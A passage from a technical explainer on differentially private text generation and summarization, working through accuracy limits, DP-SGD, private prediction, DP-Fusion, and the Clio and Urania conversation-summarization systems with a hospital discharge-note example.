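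Another patient's record has diagnosis 2, and its summary names diagnosis 2 with probability p. The two records are neighbours, so the engineer's summary must name diagnosis 2 with probability at least p/e^ε. The same is true of each of the m − 1 wrong diagnoses.

The summary names only one diagnosis, so all these probabilities together can't exceed 1:

p + (m − 1) × p/e^ε ≤ 1

Multiplying by e^ε and solving for p gives the limit:

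p ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1)

With 100 possible diagnoses and ε = 1, the summary can state the correct diagnosis at most 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% for a random guess. Being right 90% of the time requires an ε of about 6.8, and 99% requires about 9.2.

The 2.7% also appears in the table of beliefs, because the same guarantee limits how much a reader can learn from a summary. A reader who considers all 100 diagnoses equally likely gives the correct one a probability of 1%, and at ε = 1 no summary can raise that above 2.7%. A summary that reliably named the diagnosis would raise it much further. The guarantee therefore rules out an accurate summary here, because it hides the diagnosis that the summary is supposed to report.

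In *Differential Privacy*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) derive the same limit for questions where every answer is a neighbour of every other, and show that a procedure can reach it. Their example asks which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes. If all six are equally likely to be the answer and ε = ln 2 (so e^ε = 2), the best procedure names the right city with probability 2/7 and each wrong one with probability 1/7.

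Weakening the premises does not help much. If a summary listed five possible diagnoses instead of one, the right one would be among them at most 13.4% of the time at ε = 1. A procedure that always wrote "pneumonia" would be perfectly private and right for every patient with pneumonia, but it would never be right for the engineer. A small δ raises the limit by less than δ.

One could also reject premise 3 and let neighbours differ only by adding or removing a record. The engineer's note is then a neighbour of an empty file, and the same reasoning gives p ≤ e^ε/m. This bound is again 2.7% at ε = 1, but it rules out 90% accuracy only when ε is below 4.5. The stricter definition in premise 3 is the usual one for rewriting single documents. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) explains that under this definition any document is a neighbour of any other.

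Nothing in the proof depends on how M works, so a better language model or a better prompt can't get around the limit.

A discharge summary also has to report much more than a diagnosis. If it must report ten separate facts, each with 100 possible values, there are 100^10 combinations, and getting all ten right 90% of the time requires an ε of about 48. Researchers who rewrite whole documents use even larger values. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) reports that such methods need ε values such as 1,000 to produce meaningful text. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that at ε = 250, the probabilities of two different texts producing the same output may differ by a factor of e^250, a number with 109 digits.

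Such a weak guarantee rules out almost nothing. Comparing methods by ε is also unreliable. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) notes that two methods with the same ε can differ substantially in how much privacy they provide in practice.

### Protecting only some words, or summarizing many records

A hospital that wants a small ε and a useful text has to change what it protects or what it summarizes.

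The guarantee could be limited to marked words. Software marks the engineer's name, town and dates, and two documents count as neighbours if they differ only in those words. The model can then report the diagnosis because the guarantee no longer covers it. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm of this type. The analysis assumes that the software finds every sensitive word and that one group of marked words reveals nothing about another. Real tools don't fully meet either condition, because they miss some identifiers and leave clues such as pronouns.

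This approach also gives up protection of the person as a whole. Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *PIMENTO*, object that a guarantee for single tokens no longer corresponds to an individual. A neighbour could still recognise the engineer from the job, the retirement and the disease if those words are unmarked. If the hospital marks the disease as well, the model can draw on it only within the same limit, so at a small ε the summary can't reliably name it unless the unmarked text reveals it, for instance by mentioning a drug that doctors prescribe only for that disease. In that case, marking the disease achieves little.

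The proof no longer applies if the hospital summarizes many records instead, because a summary of a collection doesn't have to name the engineer's diagnosis. Removing one of 4,000 patients changes each count by at most 1. At ε = 1, noise with an average size of 1 is enough to hide that change in a single count, and it hardly affects a total of 600. Systems that summarize text this way can publish noisy counts of keywords instead of noisy counts of patients.

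In return, the hospital can no longer say anything reliable about an individual or a rare case. Only one of the department's 40 notes records the engineer's disease, and noise of the same size makes that count hard to tell from 0. The manager can still learn the common reasons patients return, but the researcher who studies this disease learns almost nothing.

The treating doctor needs the exact diagnosis and is entitled to it. Sadia and colleagues separate who may receive information from how much an answer reveals about individuals, and their system can release authorized data exactly while adding noise to the rest. The hospital can likewise protect the doctor's summary with access rules instead of noise. The researcher's request for the engineer's summary is harder to handle because the researcher is not entitled to the exact diagnosis and there are no other records to hide the engineer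 among.

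## Writing text under a differential privacy guarantee

A hospital can add random noise to a count but not to a sentence, so researchers who want a language model to write under differential privacy put the randomness into the model's training, the choice of each word, or a vote among finished texts. These methods all hide one record among many. DP-Fusion instead works on a single document and protects only the words that someone has marked in it.

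### Private training

Fine-tuning adjusts a model by means of gradients. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, and it gives the direction and size of the change that would make the model fit a training example better. An unusual note tends to produce a large gradient and so has a strong influence on the model. In 2016, Martín Abadi and colleagues published a training procedure that limits this influence, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD):

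1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in a batch.
2. Shrink every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C until its length is C.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the number of examples B.
4. Adjust the parameters by the result and go on to the next batch.

Update = (1/B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / length of gᵢ) + noise)

In a toy model with two parameters and a gradient length limit of 1, an ordinary note has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, so it stays as it is. The engineer's note has the gradient (6, 8), whose length is 10, so the software shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). No note can now move the sum by more than 1, and noise of about that size can hide any single note's contribution.

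Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget. Once training ends, the hospital can generate as many texts as it likes without using any more of the budget, because sampling from the finished model is post-processing.

The guarantee covers only the training records. If the department trains a summarizer with DP-SGD on old notes, including the engineer's, and then prompts it with the teacher's new note, the guarantee protects the engineer but not the teacher.

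Canary tests suggest that the protection works. *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models* (Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Yue and colleagues planted invented secrets in online reviews. A model trained on the reviews without differential privacy reproduced four of the five secrets. A model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 4 reproduced none, even when a secret was repeated in 100 records. This is better protection than the formal guarantee, which is extremely weak at that level of repetition.

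Sarkar and colleagues got less reassuring results with clinical notes. They used differential privacy to fine-tune GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on a public collection of hospital notes made for testing de-identification. They then had the models write synthetic notes. Even at ε = 1, protected health information reappeared in 27 of 1,304 notes, or about 2%. Leakage was higher without differential privacy, but it did not consistently rise as ε increased from 1 to 4 to 8. The researchers conclude that much of the leakage comes from fine-tuning itself and that differential privacy does not fully remove it.

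This is consistent with the mathematics of differential privacy, which doesn't guarantee that no real name will appear. A surgeon's name may be in 200 notes, and a model may write a common surname without having learned it from any of them. Leakage that hardly depends on ε would fit this explanation, and a comparison with the models before fine-tuning would test it. But a reader can't tell a coincidence from a leak. Sarkar and colleagues imagine an insurance broker who knows when a man was admitted to hospital, finds his name and that date in a synthetic note, and assumes that the note's diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease is his. A hospital that releases such notes still has to search them for identifiers.

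### Private prediction, one word at a time

Private prediction leaves the model as it is and puts the protection into the writing. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate a score. The software then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities. In private prediction, the software collects such scores from many prompts at once:

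1. Give the model the same instruction and the same text so far in B separate prompts, each with a different record.
2. Clip the scores, so that anything above C becomes C and anything below −C becomes −C.
3. Average the clipped scores for each candidate word.
4. Turn the averages into probabilities and draw the next word at random.
5. Charge the budget for that word, add it to the text and start again.

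Suppose the department uses four notes at a time, the text so far is "The patient came back because of", and only three words can follow. The model's scores are:

| Prompt contains | infection | pain | solvents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Second note | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Third note | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| The engineer's note | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| No note | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Without clipping, the averages over the four notes are 2, 0.75 and 1. The model would write "solvents" 22% of the time, although only the engineer's note mentions them.

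With C = 2, each 3 and the engineer's 10 become 2. The averages are then 1.5, 0.75 and −1. The probabilities are proportional to e^1.5 = 4.48, e^0.75 = 2.12 and e^(−1) = 0.37, so they are 64% for "infection", 30% for "pain" and 5% for "solvents". If the software replaces the engineer's note with an empty prompt, the averages become 1.75, 1 and −2, and "solvents" falls to 1.6%, so the engineer's note makes that word 3.4 times as likely.

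The worst case is higher. Exchanging one note can move a clipped score by 4, from −2 to 2, and so move the average of four by 1. If one word's average rises by 1 while the others fall by 1, its probability can grow by a factor of up to e². This single word costs ε = 2, and 100 words cost ε = 200 by simple addition. In general:

ε per word = 4C / (B × τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which is 1 in the example. The software divides the scores by τ to make the choice more or less random. With 80 notes in the batch instead of four, each word adds 0.1 to the privacy loss, so 100 words add 10. More precise accounting lowers these totals.

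Kareem Amin and others published a method of this kind in 2024. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) explains why it needs so much computation. If C is too small, clipping flattens the scores until tens of thousands of words are about equally likely, and the text turns to gibberish. The 2024 method therefore uses a C of about 10 and must offset this with large batches. The model must run once per note for every word, and Vinod and colleagues found that the method needed at least 50 to 100 runs per word to write coherently.

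### Paying only for what the notes add

Most of a score has nothing to do with any patient. A model scores "infection" higher than "carburettor" in this sentence because it was trained on English text, including some medicine. InvisibleInk, Vinod and colleagues' method, avoids using privacy budget on this general knowledge by also running the model without any note. It subtracts those scores from the scores with each note and clips only the differences. It then averages the clipped differences and adds the average to the scores without a note.

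In the example, the engineer's note changes the three scores by −1, −1 and 12. With C = 1, the 12 becomes 1. The final averages are 1.5, 0.75 and −1.75, so "infection" and "pain" keep the same scores as before. "Solvents" now has a probability of 2.6%, compared with 1.6% when an empty prompt replaces the engineer's note. One note can move an average by only 0.25, and the privacy loss for the word is ε = 0.5 instead of 2.

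The same thing happened with real notes. The differences varied about a tenth as much as the raw scores, so a C of about 1 kept more than 95% of them intact. The older method needed a C of about 8 to do the same.

The second change is to the list of words the model may choose from. Ordinary systems choose only from the 100 or so highest-scoring words, because an occasional absurd word can spoil the rest of a long text. Choosing the top 100 from the scores with notes would break the guarantee, since one note could move a word onto the list. InvisibleInk makes the list from the scores without notes and adds the words, about ten, that a single note could have moved onto it. Making the list uses none of the privacy budget because the list doesn't depend on the records. The name of a rare disease can also appear only where the model would have considered it without the notes.

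Vinod and colleagues tested the method by generating 1,000 synthetic discharge summaries of up to 500 tokens each with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They set δ to one in a million and measured quality with MAUVE, a score for how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones, where 100% is best.

| Method | Notes per text | MAUVE at ε = 1 | MAUVE at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
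| InvisibleInk | 7 | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| InvisibleInk | 31 | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| 2024 method | 127 | no text | 70.1% |

InvisibleInk did better with 7 notes per text than the older method did with 127, so it needs far less computation. But the same model, TinyLlama, scored 68.6% with no notes, so most of the quality in the table comes from what it had already learned about discharge summaries. At ε = 1, the seven notes didn't help.

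The formula for the budget shows why. For T tokens, the total privacy loss is

ρ = T × C² / (2 × B² × τ²)

where ρ is a measure that adds up more tightly than ε and that developers convert to ε at the end. With 500 tokens and ε = 10, each note can move an average score by less than 0.1. Seven notes that all favour the same word can raise its score by little more than half a point, which less than doubles its odds. With 31 notes, they can raise it by more than two points and its odds about tenfold.

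InvisibleInk has other limits. It needs the model's scores, which open models provide but many commercial services don't. It requires a trusted party to hold the raw notes. Its guarantee covers individual notes rather than patients.

### Grouping similar notes and taking the median

Averaging works badly when the notes in a batch have little in common, because the average of notes about a broken hip, a birth and a case of pneumonia describes none of them. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) therefore group the records by topic, then fill each batch from one group (*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*).

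Sorting the records into groups has to be private too. When the researchers asked an existing private clustering method for 500 groups, it found nine, most of them far too large or too small. So they took the groups from public articles based on Wikipedia instead. They counted the private records in each group, adding a little noise, which used ε = 0.1 of the privacy budget. They then kept the 60 to 80 largest groups and reassigned all the records to those. As a result, a note about a rare disease is placed in the nearest large group, with notes about other conditions.

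Their other change replaces the average with the median, the middle value. In the example with C = 2, the clipped scores for "solvents" are −2, −2, −2 and 2. The median is −2 with or without the engineer's note, so the note has no effect on that word's score. When the notes in a batch agree, removing one barely changes the scores, so generating the word adds very little to the privacy loss.

The next table gives the MAUVE score (here from 0 to 1) and the total ε for synthetic texts that Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote from batches of 64. Two samples of real texts score about 0.87 against each other.

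| Source texts | Unsorted by topic, average | Sorted, average | Sorted, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News articles | 0.63 (ε = 10) | 0.69 (ε = 10) | 0.71 (ε = 2.5) |
| Yelp reviews | 0.42 (ε = 10) | 0.45 (ε = 10) | 0.46 (ε = 2.3) |
| New York Times articles | 0.61 (ε = 10) | 0.72 (ε = 10) | 0.68 (ε = 5.1) |

The lower values of ε in the last column carry a weaker guarantee. An ordinary ε holds for any records and any output, so a hospital can tell patients in advance how strong their protection will be. The ε for the median depends on how well the particular records agree, so Amin and colleagues can calculate it only after the text is generated. If a hospital's notes disagreed more than news articles do, this ε would be higher.

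### When the budget runs out before the text does

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested the 2024 method in *SYNBENCH* on about 5,000 social media posts about drug side effects. That method saves privacy budget by taking a word from the model's prediction without the records whenever it is close enough to the prediction with them. With the published settings, the researchers got no coherent text. They lowered the temperature until the sentences made sense, but then about 90% of the words had to come from predictions with the private posts, which used up budget. The budget ran out long before they had enough synthetic posts to represent the collection. They conclude that private prediction cannot produce nearly as many texts as the original collection contains.

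Vinod and colleagues found the same problem. At ε = 10, the 2024 method wrote nothing when given 31 or fewer notes per text, because comparing the two predictions had used up the whole budget. The failure therefore seems real, but it is a failure of one method, and Sun and colleagues did not test InvisibleInk or the median in this way. Their test also required thousands of texts, while a manager who wants a summary needs only one.

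EPSVec, a newer method that Sun and colleagues did test, measures how a model's internal numbers shift when the model reads the private collection. It adds noise to that shift once and applies the noisy shift while the model writes, so ε does not grow with the length of the text. Its results varied widely between collections, and on obesity records from a hospital they were often worse than those of a classifier that always picks the most common answer.

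### Letting the records vote

Private evolution suits models that return only finished text, as many commercial ones do. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model, without showing it any record, to write many candidate texts, such as discharge notes for imaginary patients.
2. Turn the candidates and the private records into vectors, and give each record one vote for the candidate closest to it.
3. Add noise to the vote counts and keep the candidates with the most votes.
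4. Have the model paraphrase the winners to make new candidates, and repeat.

Only the vote counts depend on the records. The hospital can count the votes on its own computers, so the company that runs the large model never receives any of the notes.

Voting works well only with many notes. If a hospital uses a total of ε = 1 over ten equal rounds and the privacy losses simply add up, each round gets 0.1 and needs noise averaging 10 votes in size. A candidate with 700 votes among 4,000 notes still wins easily, but the favourite among the department's 40 notes might have only seven votes, so the noise would largely decide the result.

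Sun and colleagues compared private evolution with private training on nine collections of medical, financial and legal texts. They trained classifiers on the synthetic texts and tested them on real ones. One task was to assign hospital discharge summaries to a broad category of illness. On this task, one of the classifiers scored 76.3 out of 100 when trained on real notes, and always guessing the most common category scored 52.5.

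| Method | No privacy limit | ε = 4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | 70.7 | 63.5 | 52.2 |
| Private evolution | 64.7 | 64.9 | 62.1 |

Private evolution lost little quality as ε fell, apparently because it had learned so little from the notes. Its texts scored no more than 0.08 on MAUVE even without a privacy limit. The method can only select and reword text that the model would have produced without the notes. This may be why Vinod and colleagues found private evolution competitive with InvisibleInk on restaurant and shop reviews but clearly worse on hospital notes, which are much rarer in models' training data.

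The results for courts are worse. On Canadian refugee cases, no differentially private method that Sun and colleagues tested did significantly better than always guessing the most common outcome. Larger models did not help on these cases, where a privately trained model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion at every ε.

The same tests showed that, for every method built on an existing model, differential privacy limits what the model learns from the private records but not what it already learned about the same people from the internet. Sun and colleagues tried to infer from the synthetic texts whether certain unusual records had been in the data. At ε = 0.5, their attack on private evolution did slightly better than the theory allows over narrow ranges in three collections, though the excess rests on few errors and could be chance. One of the three was the set of posts about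 side effects, roughly a tenth of which also appeared in a public web collection. Hospital notes are rarely online, so this limitation matters less for them than for published judgments, which may have been in the model's training data in full.

### DP-Fusion and the single document

The methods so far all need many records, but DP-Fusion, by Thareja and colleagues, can work on the engineer's note alone. Software or a person first marks the sensitive words and sorts them into groups such as names, codes and dates. For each new word of the output, the program then does the following:

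1. Run the model on the document with all marked words blanked out.
2. Run it again with one group of marked words restored, and repeat this for each group.
3. Mix each restored prediction with the blanked one, using the largest share of the restored prediction that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the blanked one.
4. Average the mixtures and draw the next word.

The distance between a mixture P and the blanked prediction Q is

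D(P, Q) = ln Σ P(word)² / Q(word)

and the program applies the limit in both directions. Suppose there is one group, and the text so far is "The patient lives in". With the town blanked out, the model gives "Marden" a probability of 1% and all other words together 99%. With the town restored, "Marden" has 90%. At a limit of 0.01, the restored prediction can make up only about 1% of the mixture, and "Marden" ends up at 2%. At a limit of 0.1, it ends up at about 4%.

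Thareja and colleagues had Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, paraphrase 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the sensitive words. An attacker who knew the method and the model then tried to pick the true names, codes or dates from five options. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The next table gives the results of the most successful attack. Perplexity measures how badly the model's predictions fit the original document, and 1 is a perfect fit.

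| What the model worked from | Attacker's success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The full document | 63% | 1.03 |
| The document with marked words removed | 28% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 26% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.1 | 29% | 1.43 |

DP-Fusion did far better than two earlier private methods, whose perplexity was about 4 or more, but only about as well as removing the marked words. When another model scored the paraphrases on how much of the original they kept, DP-Fusion's beat the redacted version's 45% of the time at the stricter limit and 56% at the looser one. The reported ε is between 16 and 66 for texts of up to 900 tokens, which is too large to rule out much leakage.

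DP-Fusion at first seems to do better in a test on 181 medical case reports. People had marked more than half of the text, including symptoms and procedures, so redaction removed much of the content. On a measure of similarity to the original, the redacted version scored 0.50, DP-Fusion scored 0.63 at a limit of 5 and 0.83 at a limit of 10, and a paraphrase of the full report scored 0.84. The attacker succeeded 17% of the time at the limit of 10, compared with 69% for the full report.

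Those limits are hundreds of times looser than the ones for the court cases. Under the paper's formula, they correspond to ε = 10 and ε = 20 per token, or 3,000 and 6,000 for a 300-token text. In the town example, a limit of 5 would let the program use the restored prediction unchanged, and "Marden" would appear 90% of the time. The attack's low success rate is still some evidence of protection in practice. But the attack also did worse than blind guessing against the redacted reports, at 12%, so it may simply work badly on medical text.

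The guarantee doesn't cover a sensitive word that nobody marked. The word appears in both the blanked and restored versions, so the model can copy it even at the strictest limit. Thareja and colleagues measured the effect by marking the court cases with software instead of by hand. The best program found 96% of names but did worse on codes such as case numbers. The attacker's average success rose to 38–43%, and to 51% when the model worked from a document with the same words simply removed.

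### Synthetic records are not summaries

Apart from DP-Fusion, nearly all of these methods produce synthetic records. A synthetic discharge note might describe a fictional 61-year-old teacher who came back with an infected wound. Researchers want thousands of these notes to train other software, but the manager needs a true statement about 40 real patients, such as "infection was the most common reason for returning".

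In private prediction, the guarantee comes from clipping, averaging and random sampling, so it holds whether the prompt asks for a similar note or for a summary of what such notes have in common. The privacy loss is smaller for a summary, because the hospital needs one text instead of thousands and can put all its notes into a single batch. With InvisibleInk's formula, 40 notes, a C of 1, a temperature of 1 and a summary of 300 tokens give an ε of about 2.4. With 400 notes, ε falls to about 0.2, but the model has to run 401 times for every token.

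The evidence of quality does not carry over to summaries. MAUVE measures whether texts sound like the originals, and the classifiers measure whether they contain the right clues to a category. Neither would detect a false statement about the department. InvisibleInk also falls back on the model's general knowledge when the privacy budget is small. Vinod and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage for synthetic notes, since the text stays fluent. In a summary, it could produce a plausible sentence about why patients return to hospitals in general, and the manager would mistake it for a finding about this hospital.

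Private prediction also can't reliably produce totals or averages across notes. Each run of the model processes only one note, so it can't count how many patients had an infection or calculate an average stay. The averaged scores are highest for whatever is typical of the notes, and a figure such as "12 of 40" would be a guess.

A hospital could instead generate synthetic notes and have an ordinary model summarize them, which uses no extra privacy budget. The summary would be only as accurate as the proportions in the synthetic notes. Those proportions may be very inaccurate, since Sun and colleagues found that MAUVE fell close to zero on most collections when they trained with differential privacy. For a manager who needs to know how many patients came back with an infection, a sentence that reports a noisy count is safer.

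## Summarizing many records through groups and noisy counts

Companies that run chatbots face the manager's problem on a much larger scale. They want to know what people use the chatbot for, but finding out requires analyzing millions of private conversations. Anthropic's Clio has language models leave private details out of the summaries, while Google's Urania relies on differential privacy. Both designs could work on discharge notes or bank complaints, with some changes.

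### Clio and its model-based filters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system with five steps:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, under an instruction to omit private information.
2. Software turns the summaries into vectors and groups those that lie close together.
3. The software drops every group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private information.
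5. A model grades each description for privacy, and the software removes those that fail.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it assigned 94% to the right broad topic.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested the privacy of each stage on 5,000 real conversations. A model graded the texts from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A grade of 3, for details that fit a few thousand people, counted as acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations got a 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the individual summaries. All of the group descriptions got a 4 or 5.

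These results depend on the accuracy of the model that did the grading. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but people and models had made the unsafe examples by inserting invented private details into harmless descriptions. The score therefore shows that the model detects such insertions, but it is weaker evidence about combinations of ordinary facts, like the engineer's age, former job and disease. In an outside test with invented medical chats, *CLIOPATRA* recovered some targeted people's diseases from a local copy of Clio, and the grading model flagged none of the descriptions that revealed them.

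Several filters in a row also protect less than they seem to if they share a weakness. If three model steps each missed 10% of leaks independently, one leak in 1,000 would get through all three. But if every step treats ages and diseases as harmless, the second and third steps won't catch the leaks of this kind that the first one missed. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and explain that detailed text descriptions make a formal guarantee difficult. The protection can also change whenever the company replaces a model or edits a prompt.

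More recent evidence is better for Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026. That year, three outside research groups used it to study Claude conversations. The appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though it did link one group to a popular open-source project through distinctive wording in the group's description. This is compatible with *CLIOPATRA*'s findings, because the Imperial team worked only from published results, while *CLIOPATRA* assumed someone who could also influence what went into the system. Anthropic's staff had also read every description beforehand and removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of them, so a hospital that copied only the automatic steps could not rely on the Imperial team's result.

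### What a minimum group size protects

Dropping small groups applies the idea behind k-anonymity to topics. The minimum group size has to count people as well as records, as Clio's does, because 50 discharge notes could all belong to one patient. With a minimum of 50 people, the department's 40 notes would produce no summary.

A reader can sometimes work out a number that the software has suppressed. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The third category is missing because it is too small, but it must contain the one remaining conversation. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. In a hospital, the missing number could easily do that if the categories were test results and a colleague knew who was in the group.

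Anthropic also argues that comparing several of its studies would not help anyone identify users, because each study draws a new random sample from a different period. A department that summarizes all its notes every month lacks this protection, so a reader could use its exact group sizes to do the subtraction that revealed the engineer's 26-day stay.

### How Urania limits each conversation

Urania, which Liu and colleagues at Google built, keeps Clio's basic plan but adds noise wherever the conversations affect the result:

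1. A model summarizes each conversation in one sentence, and software turns the sentence into a vector.
2. A differentially private algorithm chooses group centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to every count and keeps the highest.
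5. A model writes the group's description from the winning keywords alone.

The list must not reveal private words either. Liu and colleagues built it from public conversations in one version. In others, they used a differentially private method to select words from the private conversations, keeping only words that many conversations share.

Urania's first prompt also asks the model to list important names and organizations in each conversation, and the guarantee doesn't cover those lists.

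### The proof, step by step

The proof follows the effect of one added conversation through each step.

The model processes each conversation separately, so adding a conversation adds one vector and leaves the others unchanged. The clustering algorithm then guarantees (ε_c, δ)-differential privacy for the centres.

Once the centres are fixed, each conversation belongs to exactly one group. Adding a conversation raises its group's size by 1, and noise calibrated to ε_size hides the change.

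The conversation can also raise up to five keyword counts by 1 each. The software adds noise to each count using a privacy parameter of ε_hist/5, so each changed count contributes a factor of at most e^(ε_hist/5), and five together contribute at most e^(ε_hist). This bound doesn't grow with the number of groups, because the conversation affects keyword counts in only one group.

The last step is post-processing, so by composition:

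ε = ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist

A keyword list built from the private conversations adds its own ε to this total.

The privacy guarantee holds even if the model ignores its instructions, as long as ordinary software enforces the five-keyword limit and the fixed list. Absurd keywords make the description worse but leave ε unchanged.

The sampling in step 4 is a weak point because the published proof assumes that every step before the keyword counts processes each conversation separately. When a group is larger than the sample, adding a conversation can displace another from the sample. Up to ten counts then change instead of five, so ε_hist could be as much as twice the stated value in groups only slightly larger than the sample. A hospital can avoid this by counting keywords in every note in the group.

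### Seventy notes, one note and none

Suppose a hospital has 400 notes in a group about patients who came back, and spends ε = 2 on the keyword counts. The noise is a whole number k, drawn with a probability proportional to e^(−0.4|k|), where 0.4 is 2 divided by 5. Its standard deviation is about 3.5. One draw might look like this:

| Keyword | Notes that contain it | Noise | Noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|
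| infection | 70 | −3 | 67 |
| pain | 41 | +2 | 43 |
| solvents | 1 | +3 | 4 |
| frostbite | 0 | +6 | 6 |

The noise is very unlikely to displace "infection", since it lowers a count by 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time. "Solvents", which only the engineer's note contains, gets a lower noisy count than a keyword that no note contains. A reader who saw all four noisy counts could not tell whether anyone in the group had worked with solvents.

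Noise also makes some rare or absent keywords look common. Among 200 keywords that appear in no note, about one will reach a noisy count of 12 or more. If the software passes on the ten keywords with the highest noisy counts and only six are actually common in the group, the other four are there by chance. The description may then mention a condition such as frostbite even if no note does.

By the same arithmetic, this design won't work for the department. If 12 of its 40 notes mention an infection, that count is no higher than the largest count noise alone is likely to produce.

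### What the budget buys

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its summaries with those of a simplified Clio. For each setting, they report the privacy budgets for centres and keywords, but these leave out the group sizes and the keyword list, which each add 1 to the total.

| Name of the setting | Centres | Keywords | Sizes | List | Total ε | Topic overlap with simplified Clio |
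|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

Without any noise, the overlap was 0.907, so writing from keywords loses little by itself. At a total epsilon of 5, nearly all the topics were gone, even though the guarantee still allows a 1% suspicion to rise to 60%. At 8, it can rise to 97%. None of these settings combines a strong guarantee with good coverage.

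Most of the loss seems to come from the clustering. As the budget shrank, the algorithm found fewer usable centres and put some centres where there were no conversations. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

Other measures barely showed this. A model acting as judge preferred the private summary to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the setting and keyword list. But when a model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both kinds averaged below 1.4, so the judge was mostly choosing between two poor descriptions. The private summaries tend to be broad, which may look like completeness. When someone asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio gave the conversation a label about Russian language support, while Urania's label was about AI applications and open-source technology.

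Similarity in meaning also stayed between 0.73 and 0.77, and was highest under the strictest setting. This measure compares each private summary with the closest non-private one, so a missing topic doesn't lower the score. For a manager who wants to know why patients return, the fall in topic overlap matters more than the judge's preference.

### The membership test

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the summaries reveal that a particular conversation was in the data. They made 100 synthetic conversations, including a sensitive medical one, and ran each system 200 times, leaving the medical conversation out of half the runs. They measured how closely any summary resembled that conversation. A detector based on this resemblance had an AUROC of 0.53 for Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 for the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is chance.

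This is weak evidence that Urania is safer. With 100 runs of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could easily produce the difference between the systems. The detector was also too simple to find much in either system. When *CLIOPATRA* applied its stronger test to Urania, the diseases it named were correct 15% to 51% of the time at ε = 25, depending on the language model, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, they were correct 58% to 100% of the time. The noise sometimes puts a wrong disease into a description, so an outsider can't be sure which diseases are correct.

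### Who disappears from the summary

Both designs protect people with rare conditions by leaving those conditions out. The engineer's note joins the nearest large group, perhaps one about common lung diseases, and its unusual keywords are dropped because the other patients' keywords are more common. The group's total still includes the engineer, even though its description is of other patients' illnesses.

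The losses probably affect some topics more than others. Between Urania's two weakest privacy settings, the number of summaries fell by 11% but the topic overlap fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they could not determine which. In a hospital, the likely omissions are rare diseases, patients who speak a minority language, and complications that affect a few people each year. A bank could miss a new type of fraud that has only a few victims so far.

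A manager who assumes such a summary is complete might cut an interpreter service because no group mentions it. The summary should therefore give the minimum group size and a noisy count of the records in groups that the software dropped. Pooling more records also helps. A disease that appears in one of the department's notes might appear in 80 notes from a whole country, enough to be detectable despite the noise. For serious but rare events, an authorized person still has to read the records. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

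Requiring a minimum group size or adding noise to the counts does not prevent harm to a whole group, for example when a description links an illness to one neighbourhood or religious community.

### Replacing clusters with categories

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from Google researchers that removes the step where Urania lost most of its topics. A model lists keywords for each document, and the software keeps only those with a noisy count above a threshold. A model then proposes categories from the remaining keywords and sorts the documents into them. The process can repeat within each category.

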